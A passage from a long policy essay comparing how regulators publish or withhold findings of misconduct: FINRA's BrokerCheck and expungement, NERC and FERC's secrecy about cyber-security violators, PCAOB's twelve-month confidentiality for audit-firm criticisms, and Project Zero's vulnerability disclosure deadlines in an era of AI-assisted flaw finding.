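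About 7 percent of the advisers had at least one such record, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. About half of the advisers who engaged in misconduct lost their jobs afterward, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year, typically at firms where more of their new colleagues had records.

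Many employers fire people who acquire a public record of misconduct, but the record doesn't keep them out of the business, because other employers can read it and hire them anyway. Perhaps those firms serve customers who never check the record. The study found more misconduct in places with older and less educated residents, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

The study counts a settlement as misconduct, although a firm may pay off a weak claim because a hearing would cost more. It also misses any misconduct that customers never noticed. Part of the fivefold difference may arise because a broker with hundreds of retail clients has more opportunities to attract a second complaint than a colleague who rarely meets a customer. Because BrokerCheck covered everyone in the study, there was no comparison group to show how much publicity had reduced misconduct.

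### How the public record decays

A broker can ask to have a customer's complaint removed from the licensing records, and with it from BrokerCheck, through a process called expungement. Arbitrators, the private judges who decide disputes between brokers and customers, hear the request, and a court has to confirm the result. FINRA's rules allow expungement if the claim was false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved in the alleged conduct. The process covers customers' allegations, which no reviewer has tested, but not FINRA's own disciplinary decisions.

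Arbitrators often heard only one side. After a customer settled, the broker could open a new case against his own employer solely to clear his record. The employer had little reason to object, since it preferred a broker with a clean record, and the customer had already been paid and had little reason to come back to contest it.

Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob examined the results in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021). FINRA publishes arbitration awards even when a complaint disappears from BrokerCheck, so they could identify brokers who had sought expungement and compare their later conduct with that of other brokers. Brokers with an earlier expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If arbitrators had been deleting only baseless claims, one would expect these brokers to behave much like their colleagues afterward. The finding can't show that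 any particular deleted complaint was true, and here too some of the gap may come from the kind of work these brokers do. But it suggests that investors lost information that would have helped them choose a broker.

FINRA first proposed a special roster of arbitrators for some of these requests in 2020. It withdrew that proposal and filed a broader one, which the SEC (2022) published for comment. Under the version in a 2023 SEC document, a broker who brings a separate case to clear his record faces three experienced arbitrators from outside the industry, drawn at random from a roster. The random draw stops the broker and the employer from choosing a sympathetic panel together. FINRA also has to notify state securities regulators, so that someone with an interest in keeping the record knows about the request. The new rules took effect in October 2023, after the period that Honigsberg and Jacob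 studied, so their result applies to the old system.

Later changes have been smaller. The SEC's *SR FINRA 2024 022 Approval Notice* (2025) covers amendments to the arbitration rules that, among other things, make the expungement provisions consistent with one another. In March 2026, FINRA opened a wider review of arbitration with *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026).

Waddell (2026), in *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules*, reported that FINRA was considering changes to deal with defamation claims over the form a firm files when a broker leaves. In that review, FINRA asked whether a drop-down menu should replace the firm's written account. A firm that fears a lawsuit may write something bland about a broker it dismissed for cheating, and a menu might make it more willing to choose the honest answer. But investors would then see a category instead of a written account that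 might have told them what happened.

### Whether it is fair to publish allegations

A broker with an unproven complaint on BrokerCheck can point out that customers win no damages in more than half of the cases that get a full arbitration hearing. According to FINRA, 10,393 customer cases closed in its arbitration forum between 2021 and 2025, and 734 of them ended in an award after a hearing on the merits. Customers won damages in 43 percent of those 734 cases. Some of those who won nothing may have had good claims but poor evidence.

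The same figures also support the case for investors. About 71 percent of the cases were settled without a ruling on whether the broker did anything wrong. A database limited to proven claims would omit nearly all of these, including the strongest, which a sensible firm would settle quickly. Although one settled complaint is weak evidence about a broker, five from unconnected customers are much harder to explain away, and an investor can count them only if each one stays on the record.

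Publishing a proven violation can still mislead readers about how serious it was. Eckert and Paredes criticized FINRA for adding a charge of failing to observe high standards of commercial honor to cases about technical rules, since customers may take it as a sign of dishonesty. They also suggested letting firms that settle publish a statement of mitigating facts alongside the settlement. That would be fairer to firms that made honest mistakes, but other firms would presumably publish such statements too.

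### Where publication by name works and how it fails

Naming offenders suits an industry with thousands of firms and customers who can easily switch between them, unlike the neighbors of a nuclear plant. It also requires faults that a reviewer can prove against a written rule and attribute to a particular firm or person. It helps that FINRA can describe Larkfield's trades in full, including the commissions, without teaching anyone to do something dangerous.

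Delay is an obvious failure. If an investigation takes three years, Larkfield's broker can take on new customers throughout, and those customers will find nothing about the case in the disciplinary database. FINRA can issue a temporary order in urgent cases, but most cases aren't urgent enough.

The system could also fail less visibly if FINRA handled more violations informally. Eckert and Paredes recommend extending the plan for minor violations to more rules and raising its $2,500 limit, which could free investigators for more serious offenses. But this would also hide some violations that FINRA now publishes, because Rule 8313 doesn't cover the letters that settle cases under the plan. Eckert and Paredes also suggest that FINRA publish information about the problems it resolves without formal action, perhaps including their number and type. Outsiders could then see how many cases were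 moving out of the public system, though not which firms were benefiting.

A drop in published sanctions is as hard to interpret as a drop in the NRC's findings. *FINRA settled actions for MSRB rule violations in 2026 so far down* (O'Donnell, 2026) reported fewer settled cases under municipal bond rules than in the year before. Benjamin Edwards, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told O'Donnell that it was hard to know whether the drop was a statistical blip or early evidence of a milder FINRA.

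If sanctions fall while customers' claims hold steady, better conduct is a less likely explanation, because claims don't depend on FINRA's willingness to punish anyone. Outsiders can also look on BrokerCheck for brokers who have settled with several customers but never faced a disciplinary charge. But they can't tell whether FINRA's examiners noticed those brokers and let them off with a warning, because that would be in the confidential examination reports.

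## Publishing violations but withholding cyber-security ones: NERC in electricity

NERC names power companies that break its operating rules, much as FINRA names brokerage firms. But when a company breaks a cyber-security rule, the public doesn't learn the company's name or what went wrong. NERC used to publish anonymous accounts of these cases. In 2019, NERC and FERC staff proposed publishing the names too, but a year later they decided to withhold both the names and the accounts.

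### How NERC handles an ordinary violation

Companies report many violations themselves, and NERC's regional bodies find others through audits, spot checks and investigations. The handling of each violation then depends mainly on how much it endangered the grid.

A violation that posed minimal risk usually becomes a compliance exception. The company fixes the problem, the regional body keeps a record, and there is no penalty. A somewhat more serious violation may go through a process called find, fix, track and report, which also ends without a penalty. For moderate violations, NERC can file a spreadsheet notice of penalty, a single table that covers many companies. It reserves the full notice of penalty, which generally concerns one company, for the most serious or complicated cases. NERC has typically filed between 75 and 120 notices at the end of each month, according to FERC's *Defendant's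 Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a brief in a lawsuit over the cyber-security cases.

An ordinary violation normally becomes public when NERC files the notice. By then, most companies have fixed the problem.

In September 2025, for example, Mississippi Power received an $86,000 penalty for getting its equipment ratings wrong. A rating is the most electricity that a line or transformer can safely carry, and the weakest component sets the limit. If a rating is too high, operators can overload a line without knowing it. *Mississippi Power Company (MPC) Noncompliant With FAC-009-1 R1*, a summary of the case by the compliance firm Certrec, reports that a check at one substation found the wrong jumpers, the short conductors that join pieces of equipment, and that the company had misidentified the weakest component. Reviews of 106 substations then found 15 facilities with inaccurate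 ratings.

Other utilities can read this and check their own jumpers. Customers can ask why the company didn't know what was in its substations. A saboteur learns very little because the ratings are now correct.

### Ten years without names

FERC approved the first cyber-security standards in 2008. They cover, among other things, software updates, staff training and background checks on people with access to important computers. NERC filed its first notices under them on July 6, 2010, and asked FERC to keep the companies' names secret. NERC's ordinary notices open with the company's name, as the one about Georgia Power did in a 2018 case, but the cyber-security notices referred to an "unidentified registered entity".

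NERC made one exception in the following nine years, according to FERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019). It was for the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity. The agency had disputed FERC's authority to fine a federal body, and nobody could have followed the case without knowing the violator's identity.

The anonymous notices could be quite informative. One filed on the first day concerned a company that had trouble tracking who should have access to its critical computers. NERC reported that the company had retrained its managers, removed access for people who had left or changed jobs, and begun matching its door-badge records to its personnel records twice a day instead of once. A security manager at another utility could have adopted most of these measures.

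FERC had foreseen some secrecy when it wrote its rules in 2006. It reasoned that even naming a company with a vulnerable system could help an attacker choose a target. It expected such cases to be limited, but NERC asked for secrecy in nearly every cyber-security case, including ones about late training.

For eight years, NERC could keep a violator's name secret by asking FERC to protect it. Under FERC's rules, information stays nonpublic while a claim for protection is pending, and the staff had no reason to rule on a claim until someone requested the information. The first request for a violator's name came in 2018, so until then nobody at FERC had decided whether NERC's claims were justified.

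### A flood of requests

Michael Mabee writes a blog about grid security and has two decades of experience processing information requests for the federal government. Between December 2018 and August 2019, he sent FERC three requests covering 253 sets of filings and about 1,500 unnamed companies. In January 2019, NRECA (2019), the association of rural electric cooperatives, joined other trade groups in opposing the release. The groups pointed out that Mabee had described his request as one for names but had asked for the full nonpublic notices. He later agreed to accept the public notices with the names written in.

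FERC's staff reviewed each company individually. They considered whether it had since repaired the fault and passed an audit, how long ago NERC had filed the notice, and whether the violation was technical or merely administrative. They also considered what the public could already learn from the notice, including anything about the company's suppliers, and whether adding the name would help an attacker. A name was likely to be safe to release if, for example, the company had broken a rule about how much detail its logs should contain and that rule had since been retired.

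One of the factors shows why a repaired violation can still be sensitive. A company can get an exception for old devices that cannot meet current security standards. FERC's brief gives the example of devices that accept only four-character passwords. If a notice about late training also mentions such an exception, the company may have trained everybody but still have the weak passwords, and publishing its name would show an attacker where to find them.

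The review lasted until January 2022. By Mabee's count in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025), FERC gave him 141 names and refused to release 1,349, or about nine in ten.

In refusals such as one from April 2020, FERC (2020) relied on Exemptions 3 and 7(F) of the Freedom of Information Act, not Exemption 4. Exemption 3 covers information that another law forbids an agency to release, in this case a 2015 law protecting critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), which includes details that could help someone plan an attack. Exemption 7(F) covers law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

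The results were sometimes hard to explain. Mabee compares two notices that NERC filed on the same day in 2010 under the standard on personnel and training. Both companies had fixed their problems. In 2019 FERC named the company with the badge records, but in 2021 it refused to name the other, which had trained the staff concerned and stopped accepting background-check confirmations by phone or email. FERC may have seen a risk elsewhere in the second company's notice. It may also have named the first company by mistake, since its covering letter did not list that case.

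### The 2019 proposal

In August 2019, while the review was under way, the FERC and NERC staffs proposed splitting each future notice into a public letter and a nonpublic attachment. The letter would give the company's name, the standard and the penalty, and the attachment would contain everything about the fault, the repair and any remaining weakness. NERC would file the notice only after the company had finished the repair, and it could still ask FERC to withhold a name in unusual cases.

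This would have reversed the old arrangement, which described the violation publicly but withheld the company's name. The staffs expected hackers to pay more attention to named companies, for instance by scanning their systems or sending fraudulent emails, but thought the letter would reveal too little to guide a focused attack.

They also saw a danger in the anonymous notices. If an employee leaked a company's name, or a reader worked it out from small details, an attacker would have both the name and a description of the fault. Publishing only the name would avoid this and reduce the chance that someone preparing a notice would forget to black out a sensitive line.

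FERC received 77 sets of comments. IRC (2019), a council of organizations that run regional grids, wanted the public letter to omit the standard violated and to withhold a company's name until it had exhausted its appeals. It also asked to exempt compliance exceptions and find, fix, track cases. Waiting for appeals is a reasonable way to avoid naming a company that turns out to be innocent. Omitting the standard would have made the letters much less useful, and arguably less fair, because readers would have seen a company's name and penalty without being able to tell a training lapse from a failure to secure its computers.

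### The decision to withhold everything

In September 2020 the staffs published a second white paper and abandoned the proposal. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FERC and NERC Staff Change Course on Disclosure of CIP Violators* (2020), says this followed "significant pushback from the regulated community". The staffs would now treat all information about cyber-security violations as CEII and refuse requests for it, and NERC would stop publishing the redacted notices. S&P Global (2020) reported that the staffs had concluded that the risks outweighed any benefit from transparency.

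Tyson Slocum, the energy director at Public Citizen, called the paper "a complete 180", according to a Utility Dive story excerpted in i360Gov's *NERC, FERC recommend public anonymity for utilities violating power system security rules*. Public Citizen had once sued for INPO's reports.

The staffs mainly argued that an attacker could combine harmless facts into a list of targets. A public letter showing that a utility paid $200,000 for breaking the standard on system security would be of little use to an attacker on its own. But NERC's public registry shows which companies run transmission lines or balance supply and demand, and a company's job advertisements may reveal what software it uses. After a few years of letters, an attacker could identify utilities that are important to the grid and repeatedly violate security standards.

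This is plausible, and fixing each violation only partly removes the risk. A company that was late with software updates in three audits may well be late again. FERC argued similarly in court that information gathered over time could expose companies through their future lapses.

Mabee replies that the registry, which lists 1,744 companies and their functions, is already more useful to terrorists than the names of past violators. He is right that the registry shows which companies matter, but an attacker could still gain something by combining it with the names, because it does not show which companies are weak.

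A better objection is that the argument has no obvious limit, because almost any fact about a utility could be useful to an attacker when combined with enough others. FERC staff found some names safe to release even though readers could match them to detailed notices. More names would presumably have been safe to release in a short letter without those details, because an attacker would have had less to combine. Withholding everything keeps these harmless names secret too.

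The broad rule has a practical defense. FERC took about three years to review Mabee's requests, and a reviewer who has to judge 1,500 companies will sometimes make a mistake. FERC can publish a withheld name later, but it can't undo a mistaken release. However, the 2019 format would also have avoided most of this work, because NERC would have separated the public facts from the sensitive ones before filing.

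### Penalties and the public's role

The staffs also argued that the law relies on penalties rather than publicity to make companies comply. Mabee believes that companies have little reason to do more than the minimum when the public cannot see their violations. In a press release about his lawsuit (michaelmabee.info, 2019), he complained of "backroom settlements and handshake penalties". FERC answered in court that he had offered no evidence that publicity would improve compliance. Outsiders also can't readily check whether secret penalties improve compliance.

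Penalties deter less if a company can pass them on to its customers. Mabee says that utilities have asked to do this at least several times, without the customers knowing. State regulators decide what many utilities may charge and could require shareholders to pay the penalties instead, but only if they know that a penalty is among the costs. Regulators' need for this information is the strongest practical reason to disclose more than the 2020 decision allows.

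It is a reason to tell state regulators, but not necessarily everyone else. FERC already has a nondisclosure agreement for state employees seeking protected information. A regulator could use it to ask about a particular utility, but might never think to ask if nothing public suggested a problem. FERC could solve this by privately notifying the relevant state whenever it lets a penalty take effect.

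The third argument in the 2020 paper was that the public has no role in the penalty process under the statute. That is accurate, but it applies equally to Mississippi Power's equipment ratings, which NERC published. People also don't have to show that they have a role in a case to request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The argument therefore gives no separate reason to treat cyber-security differently.

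### What other utilities lost

Some of the complaints about losing information came from utilities, which had learned from the anonymous detail in NERC's notices. The 2019 proposal would have moved that detail into the nonpublic attachments, and the 2020 decision removed the public notices. The staffs had promised in 2019 to keep lessons from violations available to the industry.

FERC's staff still publishes anonymous lessons from its own cyber-security audits. In the October 2025 edition, staff reported that most of the audited companies' procedures met the standards but some possible violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. FERC published another set in 2026. The regional bodies issue summaries too. WECC, which covers the western grid, uses its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026)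 to tell companies which standards and risks are getting the most attention.

A utility can learn from these reports that its peers have trouble controlling access to computers. The reports are less likely to describe in full one company's mistake and how it fixed it. NERC could send such accounts privately to the companies that need them, as INPO does with event reports. Those companies would still learn most of the lessons without attackers being informed, but the public would still be unable to judge how NERC had handled the cases.

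### Mabee v. FERC

Mabee sued FERC in the federal district court in Washington in November 2019. He had already narrowed his requests to the names, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the nonpublic notices themselves should be released.

His best argument is that the violations are old. The companies had repaired all the violations in the case more than five years before January 2025, and most of them more than ten years before. He asks what danger remains if the repairs were real. FERC's answer about devices with permanently weak passwords is convincing for notices that mention such devices, but it does not explain why a company that once failed to train a few employees should stay anonymous for 15 years. FERC's concern about repeated lapses might explain it, but that concern should also weaken as staff, equipment and owners change.

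Mabee also points out that when FERC revised its CEII rules in 2016, it said information was not CEII merely because it named a facility. FERC replies that he is in effect asking for more than names, because anyone could match the names to the public notices. This is a serious answer for the old cases, because NERC had already published the descriptions and only the names were missing. It is a weaker defense of secrecy for new cases, because NERC can choose what to publish alongside the name.

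FERC's engineers and cyber-security specialists warned that releasing the withheld names could help attackers. Mabee submitted statements from three cyber-security experts and a specialist in infrastructure security, who disagreed. In January 2024, FERC gave the judge ten sample notices to read privately, which may be the best way to settle such a dispute. Both sides asked the judge to rule without a trial. Their motions were still pending in January 2025, and no ruling appears to have followed.

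### How much the exception covers

The exception for cyber-security covers many violations, because these are the rules that companies break most often. Five cyber-security standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most frequently violated operating standard, which covers maintenance of the equipment that disconnects faulty lines, accounted for 89.

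Cyber-security standards can require a company to track every employee's access and every change to a device, which creates many chances for small errors. The figures therefore don't mean that utilities are nine times as careless about computers as about power lines. Many of the 800 cases were probably minor, but outsiders cannot find out how many because the rule withholds minor cases along with serious ones.

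The public can at least see NERC's totals, whereas INPO publishes none. NERC also reported that its backlog of unresolved violations fell by nearly half in 2025. Outsiders can read the notices for operating violations and judge whether NERC was working faster or becoming more lenient, but they cannot check this for cyber-security violations.

### The 2026 petition

On June 2, 2026, a group of grid operators and utilities asked FERC to strengthen protections for sensitive grid information. Indicated ISOs/RTOs' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* is mainly about engineering data that companies share with one another, with developers who want to connect power plants, and with researchers. FERC's rules protect such data only once a federal agency has it. The petition does not concern notices of penalty.

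The petitioners want stricter nondisclosure agreements that would require recipients to confirm they follow specific security practices. They say action is needed now because attacks are getting worse, partly due to AI, and requests for data are multiplying as developers propose new power plants and lines. New York's grid operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year.

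They repeat the argument about combining facts, which AI makes more persuasive. Disclosures that look low-risk one at a time may "compound" when someone analyzes a large volume of them. Comparing thousands of documents once took a person weeks, which gave some protection to facts that were public but scattered. Better software removes that protection. The argument strengthens the case for withholding precise technical data, but it could also justify withholding almost anything.

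The petitioners acknowledge that too much secrecy would hinder research and the planning of new lines, and they say the definition of CEII need not change. But they ask FERC to consider creating a more protected category above it, and to make people apply to the grid operator for data before applying to FERC. The companies that hold the information would then make the first decision about who may see it, and FERC would act more like an appeals court.

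### When to make an exception, and how it grows

NERC's choice to publish violations but withhold cyber-security ones suits an industry in which most faults are safe to describe but describing some would help an attacker. A general rule of secrecy would hide cases such as Mississippi Power's wrong jumpers, which should be public. FINRA's rule of near-total publication would reveal the location of a four-character password, which should stay confidential. It also helps that FERC sees the nonpublic notices, so at least one government body knows which company did what.

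The exception is hard to limit to the cases that need it. Companies benefit from secrecy whether or not it makes the grid safer, and so does a reviewer that would rather not defend its penalties in public. In four of the notices Mabee cites, NERC combined cyber-security violations with failures to keep trees away from power lines, and the companies' names stayed secret for both, although knowing that a utility was slow to trim its trees would not help a hacker. The exception will also cover more of the industry's violations as utilities put more equipment under computer control.

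Time limits on confidentiality help only if they lead to publication. FERC's protection for CEII lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it, but the information stays nonpublic after that until an official removes the label. A stricter rule would release the company's name on a fixed date unless FERC gave a specific reason to withhold it, such as a device the company still could not secure.

FERC could also publish how many requests for secrecy its staff reviewed each year and how many they refused. For cyber-security notices, both numbers would have been zero every year from 2010 to 2017.

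## Keeping findings confidential until a deadline passes

A conditional release rule would have given Peach Bottom's owner a fixed period to satisfy INPO before the public learned of the criticism. INPO has no such rule, but the body that inspects American audit firms does, and security researchers who find software flaws follow a similar one.

### Twelve months to fix an audit firm

Audit firms check the accounts that companies show to investors. American firms used to review one another's work, but in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, which is a nonprofit corporation. A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit companies listed in the United States, so it can avoid inspection only by giving up that business.

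Each PCAOB inspection report has two parts. The PCAOB publishes Part I, which describes faults in particular audits, such as accepting a client's estimate of its losses without enough evidence. Part II contains criticisms of the audit firm's quality controls, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks that should prevent bad audits throughout the firm. The law forbids the PCAOB to publish a Part II criticism if the firm deals with it to the Board's satisfaction within twelve months of the report's date.

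PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains what happens in those months. The largest firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year, are expected to share a written plan within 60 days, and other firms within six months. PCAOB staff give feedback as the plans develop. By the end of the twelve months, the firm must submit evidence of what it has done. The staff evaluate it and make a recommendation, and the Board decides on each criticism separately. If the Board decides against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The PCAOB publishes the criticism unless the SEC overturns the decision.

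Confidential findings are released fairly often. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Board ruled on firms' fixes for problems raised in 101 inspection reports. For about 66 percent of the reports, the Board was satisfied with the response to every criticism. For the other 34 percent, the firm had failed to fix at least one problem, even though firms had received staff feedback on an average of two drafts.

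### Ernst & Young's missed deadline

Auditors are not supposed to have a financial stake in the companies they audit, so their firms require staff to report their investments. When Ernst & Young (EY) checked a sample of its managers in the year to March 31, 2020, it found that 26 percent had not reported all of theirs. The PCAOB criticized the firm's controls in a report dated September 30, 2021, and gave EY until September 30, 2022 to improve them.

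The PCAOB published its criticism of EY on March 12, 2025, nearly two and a half years after the deadline. Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row*, explained that the process can drag on while a firm negotiates with the PCAOB over how to fix the problems. On the same day, the PCAOB (2025) released criticisms of four smaller firms, including one whose report dated only from December 2023.

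The twelve-month limit applies to the firm's repairs, not to the PCAOB's decision about them. In slides from 2026, the PCAOB's staff said the Board had made past decisions between four months and three years after the deadline, and proposed a target of four to nine months. In their example, a firm with a report dated March 31, 2026 would have until March 31, 2027 to fix the problems, and the Board would decide by July 31 of that year.

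Delay makes published criticism less useful. An EY client who read the criticism in 2025 learned how the firm's managers had behaved about five years earlier. The PCAOB also publishes only the original criticism, so the client could not see how EY had tried to fix the problems or why the PCAOB found those efforts inadequate. PCAOB staff are considering what else the law would let them add.

A late release can also be unfair to the firm. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* warns that a release reflects only the firm's efforts during the twelve months. If a firm solved the problem in the fourteenth month, the PCAOB would still publish the criticism, perhaps long after it was no longer true.

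### What counts as a repair

At Cedar Bend, a reviewer could measure the relief valves again. An audit firm's supervision is harder to test. The PCAOB asks whether the firm changed something relevant, designed the change well, put it into effect and can show that it works or probably will, but it does not require proof that the problem is gone. A firm that has made serious progress can pass even if a long project is unfinished.

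In 2026 PCAOB staff compared successful and unsuccessful repairs at 34 firms. Their *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* describes one firm that held training for partners on reviewing colleagues' audits, which only two of the seven reviewers attended. Other firms only asserted that their staff took due care. Successful firms tended to combine training with mandatory new checklists or outside reviewers, and to check that people used them. Firms were much more likely to satisfy the Board the first time they received a criticism than when the same criticism recurred.

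The staff also found that a badly designed repair would fail even if the next inspection went well, while a strong one could succeed even if the inspection went badly. Because inspectors look at only a sample of audits, this protects a firm from failing over one unlucky audit. But it also rewards firms for presenting a convincing program, when investors presumably care more about whether the audits improved. A large firm with a compliance department can present such a program more easily than a small one.

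### What release does to audit firms

The deadline should work best if firms lose clients when the PCAOB publishes their failures. Researchers have found some evidence that publication hurts firms, but only modestly.

In *Regulatory Oversight And Auditor Market Share*, Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff studied auditors outside the United States, only some of which the PCAOB inspects. Inspected auditors' market share rose by 4 to 6 percent after their reports became public, which suggests that clients valued the scrutiny. Auditors that the PCAOB had publicly criticized for poor quality controls gained no market share, and neither did those with many faults in individual audits. Published criticism may therefore deprive a firm of the benefit of having been inspected. But the two groups probably overlap, and a firm with weak controls may have struggled to attract clients anyway.

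*Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* tested the release more directly. It used a difference-in-difference design to compare the change in market share at firms whose Part II criticisms were published with the change at other firms. The study found no evidence that clients reacted to the release. Firms with criticisms of their audit work had already lost market share after Part I came out. Perhaps clients had already guessed from the faulty audits in Part I that a firm's controls were weak, so Part II added little.

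Small firms may feel the pressure more. In *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017), Udeh examined 158 releases from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of published criticisms affected whether small American firms gave up their registration. If the firms that left were bad at auditing public companies, their departure helped investors, even though no one had fixed the problems.

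The largest firms have little reason to fear losing clients, because a multinational company can choose among only a few auditors. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reported that the PCAOB first released criticisms of a Big Four firm only in October 2011, from a 2007 inspection. In February 2025 it published criticisms of Deloitte's controls over staff investments for the fourth inspection in a row. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* (2025) also reported that Grant Thornton, a smaller national firm, had failed over the same four inspections to fix how it supervised audits and tested clients' financial controls. A client that left Deloitte over its controls on staff investments might have moved to EY, which had the same problem.

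Even so, the share of Deloitte's partners who failed to report investments fell from 26 percent in the first of those four inspections to 20 percent in the last. The firm says it spent several years improving its system. The prospect of publication may have helped, but so may the inspections themselves.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The twelve-month rule is part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so neither the PCAOB nor the SEC can abolish it. Congress could abolish the rule. In 2025 it considered abolishing the PCAOB itself, until the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC can still change how strictly the Board applies the rule, because it appoints the Board's members, approves its budget and hears firms' appeals.

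The SEC has used the first two powers. Its chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. According to Ho (2026), *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, as chairman and three other new members in January 2026. Only George Botic stayed on from the old board. Atkins (2026), *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, supported cutting the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million.

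Appeals may also become more attractive to firms. The law firm King & Spalding, in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings*, suggests that the current SEC may be more willing to accept that a firm has adequately fixed its problems. SEC reviews of PCAOB decisions on these fixes are not public. If the SEC began to overturn more of those decisions, outsiders would see fewer findings released but would not learn which firms had won their appeals.

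The PCAOB's new board has continued to publish, and on September 1, 2026, it released criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). A better test of the board's strictness will be whether the share of firms that fail stays near 34 percent, its level in 2024.

The rule can also become less effective at an earlier stage, if inspectors write fewer criticisms. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions a steep drop in the number of seriously deficient audits that inspectors found at the Big Four. The PCAOB had published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but did not explain this one. The firms may have improved, but if inspectors have become more lenient, fewer problems will reach Part II and be subject to the deadline.

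Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reported that on November 2, 2026 the SEC approved the final amendments to a new standard for quality controls, which takes effect on December 15. The PCAOB's staff want to build inspections around the standard. They would still examine individual audits, but if they spent more of their time on controls, a larger share of their findings would start out confidential.

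### Ninety days to fix a flaw in software

Software researchers developed their disclosure deadline without a statute. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes the details. The finder needs no legal power over the maker to enforce the deadline, because they already have the information and can publish it.

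Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw before it publishes the technical details. Suppose it reports a flaw in Petrel, an invented document viewer, on September 1, 2026, which makes the deadline November 30. If Petrel's maker hasn't issued a patch by then, Project Zero publishes anyway. If the maker issues a patch on October 16, Project Zero waits 30 days, until November 15, before publishing. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* explains that the extra time lets businesses install patches before attackers can read how the flaw works.

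The maker can get a short extension if, before the deadline, it promises to release a patch on a specific day within 14 days after the deadline, in this case by December 14. Project Zero added this option in 2015. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the change followed a controversy over the team's publication of flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the deadline. Requiring a date is sensible because it gives more time to makers that have nearly finished and usually excludes those that have barely started.

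If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90, so Petrel's maker would have until September 8. Secrecy is much less useful then, because it mainly keeps the information from the victims. Even without a patch, Petrel's users could stop opening documents from strangers if they knew about the attacks.

Since September 11, 2026, a European Union law has required makers to report flaws under active attack to the authorities within 24 hours and to provide more detail within 72 hours. The May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, explained the requirement in advance. These reports let officials start warning essential services while the maker works on the patch and the technical details stay confidential.

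### Announcing the flaw but not the details

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces a finding about a week after reporting it to the maker. The announcement names the maker and the product, and gives the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Google is applying the same policy to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws.

Around September 8, the public would learn that Petrel had a flaw of some kind and that its maker had until November 30 to fix it. Companies that build Petrel's code into their own products could prepare to install the patch. Before the trial, they might have learned of the problem only after the patch came out, and their users would have stayed exposed until they installed it.

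The announcement also makes the deadline public, so anyone can check whether Petrel's maker met it and whether Google published when it promised to. When the PCAOB delays a decision, the public doesn't know that a criticism is pending.

iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reported Willis's view that this would not help attackers, because the team withholds technical details and anything else that would materially help them find the flaw. That is convincing for a product like Windows, which everyone already assumes has undiscovered flaws. It is less convincing for a small program. An attacker who learns that a few thousand lines of code contain a serious flaw has a good reason to search them, and AI has made searching much cheaper. FERC's staff rejected a similar format for utilities in 2020, but a utility may keep its weakness for years, while Petrel's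 should be gone in three months.

### How AI changes the deadline

AI has made it harder to decide how long findings should stay confidential. On August 18, 2026, the security company Mandiant published early results from an AI system that had found more than 100 critical flaws in two days, according to the August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). If attackers can search as quickly, they are more likely to find a privately reported flaw themselves while it is still confidential.

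Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that someone else will find the flaw in Petrel. Over a three-month deadline, the chance is about 14 percent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30 percent, the three-month chance rises to about 66 percent, and Petrel's users would probably be safer with a deadline of a few weeks. AI also weakens the case for the extra 30 days after a patch, because an attacker can use it to compare the old and new versions and work out what the maker fixed.

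The people who write patches are getting more reports than they can handle. A team that received 100 reports on the same day would have to fix more than one flaw a day to meet a 90-day deadline, and much open-source software depends on a few volunteers. *Policy Pulse* (July 2026) described maintainers as overwhelmed. Publishing every flaw they had failed to fix would expose their users without giving the maintainers more time to work.

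Project Zero's 2025 trial left the 90-day deadline unchanged. Shorter deadlines would be easier to justify if finders supplied a tested patch with each report, or reported the most dangerous flaws first. Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to an article calling for faster repairs and sustained investment in automating them. Anthropic has begun writing rules for the flaws its own models find, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says it is trying to follow existing practice while allowing for the speed and number of such discoveries.

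### What a deadline needs

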